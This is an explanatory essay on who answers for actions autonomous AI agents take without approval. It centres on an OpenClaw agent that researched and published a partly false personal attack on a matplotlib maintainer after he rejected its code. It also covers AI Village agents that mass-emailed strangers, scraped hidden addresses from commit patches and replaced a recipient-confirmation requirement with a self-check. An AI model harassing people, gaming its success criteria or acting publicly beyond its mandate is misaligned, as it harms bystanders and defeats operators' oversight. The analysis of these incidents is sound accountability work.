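# AI agents under loose human direction: who answers for actions nobody approved

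## How one broad instruction becomes many actions nobody approved

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can send emails, post on websites and change software as well as write text. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it its goal and can stop it. Some operators assign small tasks and check each step. Others give a broad goal, such as "improve open-source software", without specifying the actions, recipients or limits. The agent decides these itself and may run for days. Since late 2025, agents working this way have emailed strangers and sent unrequested code to software projects. In February 2026, one published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

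Such actions usually lack specific approval, meaning a person's decision to allow one particular action before the agent takes it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps its state between sessions, plans in several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. By that definition, the ability to act without specific approval is one of the things people install the software for.

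### Open-source projects, maintainers and pull requests

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Much of it is on GitHub, a website that stores code and hosts discussion about it. To fix a fault, a person copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. The project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, must review the pull request and then accept or close it.

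This arrangement suits an agent with a broad goal. Projects expect code from strangers, the whole exchange happens in text, and there is always another bug to fix. It is harder on maintainers, because an agent can produce a change faster than a person can check it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month, describes the strain in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Low-quality contributions from coding agents had grown so much that the project began to require a human behind any new code who could show that they understood the change. At first, people were pasting in AI output. By early February 2026, Shambaugh was seeing agents that acted entirely on their own, and he attributed the acceleration partly to a program called OpenClaw.

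### OpenClaw and how far it has spread

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run a persistent agent on their own machines, with a choice of models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Within three days he changed the name again, to OpenClaw. OpenAI hired him in February, and a non-profit foundation has looked after the project since July.

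OpenClaw became popular extremely fast. By 15 February, it had 196,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly public bookmarks, and 600 contributors (Willison, 2026). *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026) gives 373,616 stars for 21 May. Stars measure interest more than use, though. The most recent figure for use is the project's own. When OpenClaw announced its foundation, it reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week, but didn't define a claw or say how many people used the software.

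Agents can far outnumber the people who own them. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network for agents that claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of its launch in January. Security researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per person. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The 4.5 million figure deserves the same caution, especially since TechSpot's coverage of OpenClaw's 2.0 release described a smaller, more committed group of users. They mostly ran dull chores such as watching an inbox, so most OpenClaw agents probably never bother a stranger.

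### What the agent consists of

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the operator's machine and links messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord to a language model. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, notes that OpenClaw agents typically rely on an outside model such as Claude or GPT for reasoning and planning, and may send it the user's messages, files and emails as context. An operator can also run a model locally. Either way, no central OpenClaw server connects the user to the agent, so no company can switch all of these agents off.

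An OpenClaw agent acts through tools that let it run commands, read and write files, operate a browser and use any accounts the operator has connected. These may be the operator's own accounts or ones made for the agent. When the agent uses an account, it acts in the account holder's name, whether or not that person chose the action.

OpenClaw can ask permission before running a command, but according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, by default it runs commands on the user's own machine without asking. By contrast, The Information reported that Anthropic's Claude Cowork asks by default before it edits files.

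A language model retains nothing between one session and the next unless software feeds the old material back in. OpenClaw does this with plain-text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating rules.
- SOUL.md, the soul document, sets the agent's character, tone and principles.
- MEMORY.md keeps facts and decisions for the long term.
- A dated log records what happened each day.

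The rules and the soul document go into every session. MEMORY.md goes only into the agent's main private session. The recommended practice is to read today's and yesterday's logs at the start.

The agent can write to these files as well as read them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for a new agent, includes an instruction to tell the user about any change and ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve". So by its fourth week, an agent may be following instructions that its operator never wrote and perhaps never read.

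### What starts it, and how it picks the next task

Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a message, a persistent agent also starts on a timer. In early 2026 OpenClaw's timer, called the heartbeat, prompted the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for people who signed in through an Anthropic account. OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, but *Heartbeat migration* explains that first setup still creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. An operator can also add standing orders, which OpenClaw's *Automation* describes as "permanent operating authority for defined programs".

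The agent can also create scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, deleting a conversation leaves its jobs in place. The software warns about this before deletion, but an operator who clicks past the warning may believe the agent has stopped when it hasn't.

Each time the agent wakes, the same cycle runs:

1. The software gathers the rules, the soul document, any notes and the prompt for this check into one long text and sends it to the model.
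2. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to search GitHub for open bug reports.
3. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model returns a final reply. Along the way the agent may save notes for next time.

In this cycle, the model chooses each sub-task based on the goal and the results of the last steps, rather than from a preset list. Suppose an operator tells an agent only to "improve open-source scientific software." On its first wake, the agent finds a project with an unfixed bug, writes a fix and opens a pull request. Half an hour later, it follows its notes back to the pull request, where a maintainer has asked for a test, so it adds one and replies. Later the maintainer closes the pull request. The agent might drop the matter, argue in the comments,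 try another project or write a blog post about what happened. The operator's instruction doesn't determine which. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, but by the tenth the agent may be doing something its operator never imagined.

A milder case occurred at Northeastern University. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that needed email, installed the software for it and began sending messages, without anyone telling them how. One of them, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The recipients were colleagues who knew where the agent came from and whom to ask about it. The account is an anecdote, told fairly cheerfully, from Mira's introduction on the lab's website, which either the agent or a human collaborator wrote.

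The wording of OpenClaw's default rules on public actions has loosened. The earlier version, *AGENTS.md*, listed emails, tweets, public posts and "anything that leaves the machine" under the heading "Ask first". The current *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent freely do anything the user asked for, including sending messages and posts on the user's behalf, and requires it to ask first only about public or outbound actions "the user did not request". This works well enough for a narrow task such as emailing the dentist, because the user has plainly requested the email.

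A broad goal makes it much less clear which actions the operator requested. An operator who typed "improve open-source scientific software" probably requested the pull request, but may not have requested the argument in the comments or the blog post. The model has to decide, so the system that needs permission also judges whether it needs permission. The permission rule is only text in the prompt, which a model can misread and the operator or the agent can edit.

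### How much one person can see

Suppose the invented agent wakes every 30 minutes and takes three public actions each time. That makes 48 wakes and 144 actions a day. If exactly one of those actions is harmful and the operator reads five at random, the operator has about a 3.5% chance of reading the harmful one.

Real agents often act less frequently than this, and at the hourly setting the total would be 72. But five a day is too high for some operators. Shambaugh, on The Shamblog, describes people who start an agent and come back a week later. At the invented rate, that means 1,008 actions. No action is specifically approved in any of these versions, because reading a post after it has gone out doesn't approve it.

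If the operator had to approve every action in advance, most of the point of having an agent would be lost. At two minutes per action, approving 144 actions would take four hours and 48 minutes a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the checking would also get worse. Agents produce steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and people who face repeated permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they allow. This is a position paper that relies on older research into automation, and some of its evidence on agents is early, but it gives good reason to doubt that a log full of approvals proves someone checked the actions.

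### Four things "nobody approved it" can mean

When an agent does something unwelcome, its operator may say "I didn't tell it to do that." The sentence can be perfectly true and leave a lot open. Four different conditions hide behind it:

1. The operator did not direct the action. The operator set the goal and the agent picked the action. The operator may still have watched it happen.
2. The operator did not review the action. Someone can direct an action without reviewing it, by ordering emails to forty maintainers and reading none of them.
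3. The operator did not know of the action. The operator knew that an agent was running, but not that it had done this. Knowing is less than reviewing: a notice that the agent "replied to three comments" gives knowledge of the replies and no idea what is in them.
4. The person did not know that an agent existed. Since an operator is by definition whoever set the agent up, this normally describes someone else, such as an account holder or the owner of the machine.

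In the first three conditions, a person chose to run an agent and could have limited or stopped it. In the fourth, the person whose name is on the action may not have had that chance. It can also be unclear who the operator is. Flux, another agent on the Bau Lab page, began through a conversation with a different agent rather than through human setup.

All four can look identical from outside, because a maintainer reading a strange pull request sees only an account name and some text. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, an entry in an index of coding agents, says that OpenClaw works through the developer's own identity and leaves no public mark that the index can attribute to it.

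### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the invented agent reports a security hole that doesn't exist, and a maintainer loses a weekend to it. Someone is morally responsible if it is fair to blame them for this or expect them to put it right. An identified party is accountable if they must explain what happened and face consequences. Someone is liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Each can occur without the others. An employer may be liable for an employee's mistake even though no manager was to blame, and a person may be to blame even though nobody can find out who they are.

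An accountability gap exists when an agent causes harm and no identified party has to answer for it. Shambaugh holds that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, but only "in theory", given that the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. This complaint about accountability is separate from the philosophers' question of whether anyone is to blame. The gap also doesn't depend on how closely the operator watches the agent. An operator can read all 144 of the agent's daily actions and still leave a gap by using a throwaway account and never replying to anyone. There is no gap if the operator reads none of them but puts a real name on the agent's profile and deals with complaints.

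## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed it because the project requires a human contributor behind any new code. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It later apologised, but the article stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects. About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the article or read it in advance.

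### The pull request and the article

The proposed change was routine. An open issue (a public note about a fault or possible improvement) suggested replacing one way of stacking arrays of numbers with a faster one. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the agent's opening message, in which it limited the swap to places where it had checked that this was safe and repeated the speed tests from the issue. The new method took 36% less time in one test (13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63) and 24% less in the other.

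Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that the issue carried the label "Good first issue", which projects put on easy tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the pull request with a comment that the issue was meant for human contributors. He later explained on the same page that matplotlib's maintainers wanted to bring in new programmers, and that speed was only one of their aims. So the agent was right on one point, that nobody had rejected its code for being bad.

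The agent published its own log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work, under the note "Research the target", and counted at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. Then it wrote the article, put it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request, all of which it listed under the heading "Counterattack". The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted again.

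The article mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him and refused the agent's 36%. The comparison favoured the agent, which had taken the 36% from the issue and left out the other test, where the saving was about the same as Shambaugh's. The article also attacked his motives, claiming that AI threatened him, that he was insecure and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

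The log ended with the agent's plans to watch how Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". One of the lessons the agent drew was "Research is weaponizable".

Shambaugh replied patiently on the pull request, telling the agent that it should have asked for an explanation first and that personal attacks like this would normally lead to an immediate ban. The agent published an apology. On 12 February, the day Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, Willison observed that the agent still seemed to be active across several projects and was blogging as it went.

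Shambaugh was an unusually well-prepared target. He recognised the author as an agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive person was after him. He had already removed his details from data brokers' records, and he had time to spend hours writing a reply that same day. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a 9 March interview for an actuaries' magazine, he told Weiss that the article had not bothered him personally and that he didn't consider it libellous. He worried about what other readers would make of it, and he had some reason to. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy sided with the agent.

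### What the operator said

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the system. This setup kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the strangers the agent would contact, and switching models made it harder for an AI company to notice a problem.

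The Shamblog reproduces the agent's goal, which was to be "an autonomous scientific coder". Its instructions were "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs [pull requests]." The operator told it to create its own recurring reminders to look for projects, change code, check for mentions of its name and respond to issues. They also had it build a website and blog often about its work, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages.

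Day to day, the operator sent replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

That last message matters because it removed a check on the agent. The agent had been bringing comments from strangers to the operator, which was at least a crude check, and the operator told it to stop asking. People often describe this sort of case as a failure to supervise, but the operator's part in it went beyond inattention.

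The operator denied both telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and reviewing the article before it went out. Between these two denials, the published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is an admission, but judging from the context, the operator almost certainly left out a "not". The operator also claimed not to know why the agent had written the article.

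After the agent reported negative feedback on the matplotlib pull request, the operator sent one correction, "you should act more professional". The operator's apology to Shambaugh was conditional. The Decoder quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

### The soul document

The operator also published the agent's soul document. Skills421's *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026) reproduces OpenClaw's default version from the same month, so readers can see what had changed.

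| OpenClaw's default, February 2026 | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | No equivalent |
| "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No equivalent |
| "Remember you're a guest." | No equivalent |
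| "Private things stay private. Period." | "Don't leak private shit." |
| No equivalent | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| No equivalent | "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech." |
| No equivalent | "Don't be an asshole." |
| No equivalent | "Everything else is fair game." |

Both files instruct the agent to figure things out before asking for help, to update the file as it learns, and to tell the user when it changes the file.

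Nothing in Rathbun's file orders an attack, and one line fairly plainly forbids it. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It is a character sketch in plain English, whereas people who want a model to misbehave usually resort to jailbreaks, which are elaborate prompts designed to get around its safety training. In March he offered Weiss the explanation that a model predicts text that fits the role it has been given, and that the internet is full of proud, opinionated people lashing out after a rejection. On this view, the agent attacked him because doing so fit its character.

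The explanation is plausible, but the lines missing from Rathbun's file may matter as much as the added ones. The default file included two instructions to be careful about acting in public, and Rathbun's had no such instruction. OpenClaw's default operating rules at the time also included an instruction to ask before posting publicly, but even if Rathbun's copy still contained it, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to answer people without asking.

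Much of the file's wording may also have come from the "Molty prompt", a text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* that users can paste into an agent to make it rewrite its own soul document. Six of the prompt's instructions appear almost word for word in Rathbun's file: the ban on opening with "Great question", the order to stop hedging, and the lines on brevity, humour, calling things out and swearing. The prompt also includes the instruction "Delete every rule that sounds corporate". An agent following it might well have deleted a rule about asking before acting externally, since such a rule sounds quite corporate.

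The prompt may be too recent to explain the attack. A post on the forum Indie Hackers, *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), reproduced it on 14 February, three days after the attack, and credited it to OpenClaw's author. The prompt must have existed before then, but it's not clear for how long. If the operator used it before 11 February, it may explain both the sharp tone and the missing cautions. If the operator used it later, the published file is not the one the agent had when it wrote the article, and can't explain the attack. Another possibility is that the prompt and the file both borrowed from some earlier text.

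OpenClaw has since changed its default template. A copy from July 2026 still had the older cautions, but the current one tells the agent to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Near the top, it also links to the personality guide for anyone who wants "a sharper version". The guide warns that "Personality is not permission to be sloppy" and advises users to check that the tone suits public replies, but a new user who follows the link will also find a prompt that could remove the template's caution.

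### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the article without the operator directing, reviewing or approving it.
- **20%:** the operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5%:** there was no agent, and a person wrote the article or produced it in an ordinary chat session.

These are one person's judgement and were not calculated. He published his evidence, though, so readers can check how much each piece can support.

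The most striking evidence is the activity record. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public actions from GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours in. No one person types for 59 hours, so the record is strong evidence against a human pretending to be an agent.

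The GitHub record is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack. It would look the same if someone had sent the agent one message, such as "write a post calling him out", and then left it alone. Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss that someone might have steered the agent for part of the time, but not for all of it. The messages between operator and agent would mostly settle the question, but Shambaugh had only the actions visible on GitHub.

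The writing is also good evidence that a language model wrote the article, but it doesn't show whether a person asked for it, because a model would write in much the same style either way. The agent published two long, researched posts back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts contain factual errors and many habits common in AI text, including bold phrases, headings, lists and dashes. The operator's statement, by contrast, wanders and contains spelling mistakes. It has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that someone typed it in a word processor and pasted it in.

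The agent's later behaviour gives some support to the operator's story. It apologised and made no further attacks, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. The article stayed up after the apology, as one would expect if nobody was paying attention. Shambaugh also points out that there was little reason to expect the article to go viral.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The agent wrote in a comment that it received no guidance to stop arguing with maintainers until after the matplotlib incident. In the same comment, it argued that an operator has less power over an agent than a boss has over an employee, and it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it. The agent also published a copy of its soul document, which matches the operator's copy except that it lacks the last several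 lines. Since the operator could post to the agent's blog, the two copies don't independently confirm each other.

So the public record nearly rules out the 5% explanation. Choosing between the other two depends largely on whether one believes an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their own role. A 75% chance of autonomy is reasonable, given that OpenClaw agents can do all of this by themselves, but a much higher figure would be hard to defend.

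Within the 75%, Shambaugh saw a range of possibilities. At one end, the operator wrote a combative soul document and neglected the consequences. At the other, the agent edited the file bit by bit until it became combative. Misspellings such as "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote parts of it, while other lines read like AI text. The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, early on. Shambaugh thought the truth probably lay in between, with a few lines from the operator and some edits by the agent. But the AI-sounding lines could also have come from the Molty prompt, if the operator pasted it in, rather than from gradual edits by the agent.

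### The sceptics' case

Several writers thought a person was probably more involved. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* described the agent as "likely prompted by its operator". Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value, and suspected a mixture of generated text and human intervention. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that nobody could tell from the information online whether the agent had acted by itself. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might behave this way unprompted, but added that it was trivial to prompt one to do so.

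A commenter on The Shamblog who signed as Évelyne made a more specific objection. She thought the attack broke too sharply from the tone of the agent's other posts, and doubted that a model could stay in character so well without help. She suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally, and retaliated through the character. This is psychologically plausible, and it would explain why a dispute about a tiny speed improvement became so heated. But she gives too little weight to the soul document, which had primed the agent for this kind of quarrel, if the published version is the right one.

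Some background evidence also supports the sceptics. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as agents. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency one or two hours after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, which could suggest a profit motive. Shambaugh thinks it was more likely launched by opportunists with no connection to the operator, and the timing is consistent with that.

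Some conclusions hold whichever explanation is true. Shambaugh became the target of a long, personal and partly false article because he had applied his project's rules, and he could not tell who was behind it. Whoever controlled the account could have taken the article down but left it up for days. His main point, that this kind of harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace, also holds. Even if the operator ordered the article, that may have taken only a one-sentence instruction.

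Other conclusions hold only if the agent acted alone. If someone prompted the attack, the case isn't evidence that a model will attack a person unprompted. The soul document can explain the attack only if the agent was following it at the time. Shambaugh has argued that the exact degree of autonomy changes little for the rest of us. It doesn't change the harm to the target, but it does matter for preventing such attacks. A rule that made the agent wait for specific approval before posting would have stopped an unprompted attack, but not one the operator wanted.

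### When the operator could have stepped in

Taking the operator's account as true, there were at least seven occasions on which they could have prevented the attack or limited the damage:

1. When they set the goal, they could have restricted the agent to projects that accept AI contributions, or told it not to publish anything about named people.
2. When the soul document acquired its combative lines, they could have read it. The file told the agent to report any changes, yet the operator could not say when two of the lines had arrived.
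3. When the agent passed on comments from maintainers, they could have read them before it answered.
4. On 11 February, they could have looked at the blog. The article and the log were both there, on the site that the operator had asked for in order to keep track of the agent.
5. When the agent reported the bad reaction, they could have opened the link, removed the article and written to Shambaugh. They sent the five-word correction.
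6. On 12 February, Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.
7. On any of the following days, they could have switched it off.

The fifth is the hardest to excuse. Until then, the operator could say they hadn't known of the article. Afterwards, they knew the agent had upset people on a particular pull request, and they could have found out why in a minute or two. This criticism holds even if the operator lied about the rest, because someone who had secretly ordered the article could also have taken it down.

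The agent ran for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why in their statement. Shambaugh guesses that once the story went viral, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet soon afterwards. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

The operator suffered few consequences. They lost the agent and faced a good deal of anger, which they attributed to "the mob", but the angry people didn't know their name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. There was a fair case for this restraint, since thousands of furious strangers are a poor substitute for a proper process, but no proper process was available either. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the person would have required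 subpoenas for GitHub and then for an email provider, and might still not have revealed a name.

### Ars Technica's false quotations

A second AI error about Shambaugh followed within days, and this time it was clear who was responsible. On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story on the attack with quotations, attributed to his blog, that he had never written. 404 Media reproduces one that began "As autonomous systems become more common". Shambaugh pointed out the fabrication, and Ars withdrew the story.

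On 15 February, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) said that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The site acknowledged that publishing them went against its written policy on AI. Its editors had reviewed recent work and found no other cases.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, then gave his own explanation, reported in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had not checked the quotations in his notes against the original blog. He also said his co-author, Kyle Orland, was not to blame, and apologised to Shambaugh. Futurism later confirmed that Ars had dismissed Edwards, and Daring Fireball (2026) dates the dismissal to the end of February.

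The correction had flaws. Ars had removed the article's text, and Shambaugh asked the site to restore it and state the specific reason for the retraction. Some readers had already taken "this story did not meet our standards" to mean that the attack had not happened as he described. Even so, he considered the episode an example of the system working. The more than 1,300 people who commented on the editor's note knew whom to be unhappy with, and Ars wanted to repair its reputation.

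If the operator's account is true, in both cases a language model produced false material about Shambaugh and the person using it didn't check it before it went out. Ars identified the fault within two days, and the reporter lost his job within about two weeks. But on 9 March, Shambaugh would still have had to go to court to find out who had run MJ Rathbun.

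## AI Village's unsolicited emails and an operator who replied

In the week of Christmas 2025, ten AI agents whose goal was to do "random acts of kindness" sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. Some went to famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the text standard UTF-8. Pike was furious. The agents belonged to AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. Unlike MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, Sage was easy to find, and within a day it had replied to its critics and told the agents to stop.

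### The goal

AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent gets its own computer, a Google account with email, and access to a group chat. The organisers post a goal, usually a new one each Monday, and rarely step in afterwards because they want to see what the agents do by themselves.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page on that week, reproduces the 22 December message that set the goal. The goal was for the agents to "collectively do as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The ten agents were also advised to pursue many directions in parallel. The message didn't mention email or limit whom they could contact.

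Four of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7), three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, two on Google's Gemini and one on DeepSeek-V3.2.

The organisers give the number of emails only as "hundreds". On the first day Haiku sent 24 and Opus sent 11, and by Christmas Day a running tally had reached 157 "acts", though it is unclear whether that covers one agent or all ten. The daily figures and the tally come from an account written by a Claude model, and the page warns that it may contain errors. No person appears to have reviewed any of the emails before they were sent. This was the main complaint in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025), and the organisers didn't dispute it.

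### How "be kind" became email

Within minutes of receiving the goal, the agents divided the work. Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub, Haiku would thank people in AI, and Opus would thank open-source maintainers. Opus began with Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a software library that millions of projects use. On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the next day to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton.

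A language model can easily write a thank-you note to a famous programmer, because the programmer's achievements are all over its training data and it doesn't need to learn what the person wants. The agents already had email, and ten thank-you notes take much less effort than one useful favour. But famous people are also likely to get more unwanted mail than almost anyone.

The goal required recipients to confirm their appreciation, which was a safeguard of sorts. The agents replaced this requirement with an easier check they called "Law M", in which an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked that the count in its Sent folder had gone up by one. Once this proved that an email had gone out, they logged it as a completed act. GPT-5.2 made confirmation even less likely by writing "no reply needed" in a note to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit. By Christmas Day,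 according to AI Digest, the agents had received one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada.

They also needed addresses. On GitHub, each saved change to a project's code is called a commit, and adding ".patch" to a commit's web address shows its raw text, including the author's email address. This works even if the author has hidden the address on their profile. Opus discovered the trick on Christmas Eve. The next day it used it on Pike, and Willison reconstructed what happened from AI Village's public logs (times are in UTC):

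- **18:37:** Opus has found Pike's address in a Go commit and typed it into Gmail, but its session on the computer ends before it can write anything.
- **18:39:** It has added a subject line, and the session ends again.
- **18:42:** It has typed six paragraphs about Pike's career but hasn't clicked Send.
- **18:43:** It has sent the email, checked that the Sent folder has gone from 58 to 59, and announced "Act #3 COMPLETE". It starts looking for a fourth recipient.

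The process took about six minutes. Opus stopped three times to post a progress note, and a person could have stepped in at any of those points. But nobody was assigned to read the notes before the email went out.

### Pike's reaction and the organisers' reply

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities, adding "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He objected to the money spent on AI and the environmental damage it causes, and to having a machine thank him for "striving for simpler software". *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* also quotes him as saying that companies had trained AI partly on his work "without attribution or compensation". A better-written email wouldn't have helped, because his anger was about much more than the email.

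Two other programmers complained directly to the agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, told Opus that spamming people was not a kindness and asked it to confirm that it had raised the subject with the other agents. The organisers' page puts both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which can't be right for van Rossum, since Opus didn't email him until 18:28. The agents probably found the complaints on the 26th. The date matters because, if the page were right about Abramov, Opus would have written to Pike half an hour after reading his complaint.

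On 26 December, less than 24 hours after the email to Pike, AI Village co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the email ban, Binksmith also banned GitHub pull requests and comments. Without the second ban, the agents might have gone from emailing maintainers to posting on their projects. They spent the rest of the day writing a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and building a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and waited all afternoon, but he didn't answer.

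Binksmith also replied publicly to Willison that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so the team "haven't really grappled with what to do about this behaviour until now". Binksmith expected that the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations while pursuing a goal to reduce poverty.

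That concession was fair, because the warning signs were two months old. AI Digest's summaries from the autumn describe agents emailing more than 50 charities in October, with no response, and then sending more than 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game in November. AI Village's own blog reported on 21 November that the Claude agents had sent about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them containing false statements. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that only dozens arrived, because the agents had invented the other addresses. The blog post treated this as a lucky escape, but better agents were bound to find real addresses, and a month later Opus was doing so.

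### Did the change work?

At first the fix was only an instruction. Willison thought this a poor solution when Sage could have cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere. Sage would therefore have needed some instruction even if it had cut off the accounts.

By mid-2026 Sage had added a stronger check. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool. The organisers approve or deny each request based on whether the message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient". According to Binksmith, the agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it at all. Still, the only safeguard after a denial is a prompt instructing the agent not to go ahead. Agents don't need approval to reply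 to someone who wrote first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. The rule was still in the July 2026 version of AI Village's FAQ, by which time the agents were running for eight hours a day instead of four.

The change seems to have solved the narrow problem of unsolicited email. The organisers' accounts of later runs describe no other mass mailing to strangers, though the organisers are not a neutral source. In February 2026, the agents had to get a park cleaned, a task that needs people. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that their formal requests for human helpers got no response, but 13 people signed up, at least some of whom had come across the project online. These volunteers chose to take part, but they still bore some risk from the agents' mistakes, since the instructions for one park gave the address of another three miles away until an agent noticed.

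The agents' output moved to places that the rule didn't cover. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) describes how, for a goal in March, they opened more than 20 issues on outside projects within 30 minutes, some of them reporting problems that turned out not to exist. The projects were about AI agents, but a GitHub issue usually reaches a human maintainer. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) recounts that during a fundraiser soon afterwards, Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Presumably a person pays to run that site. In the same fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two forums for humans.

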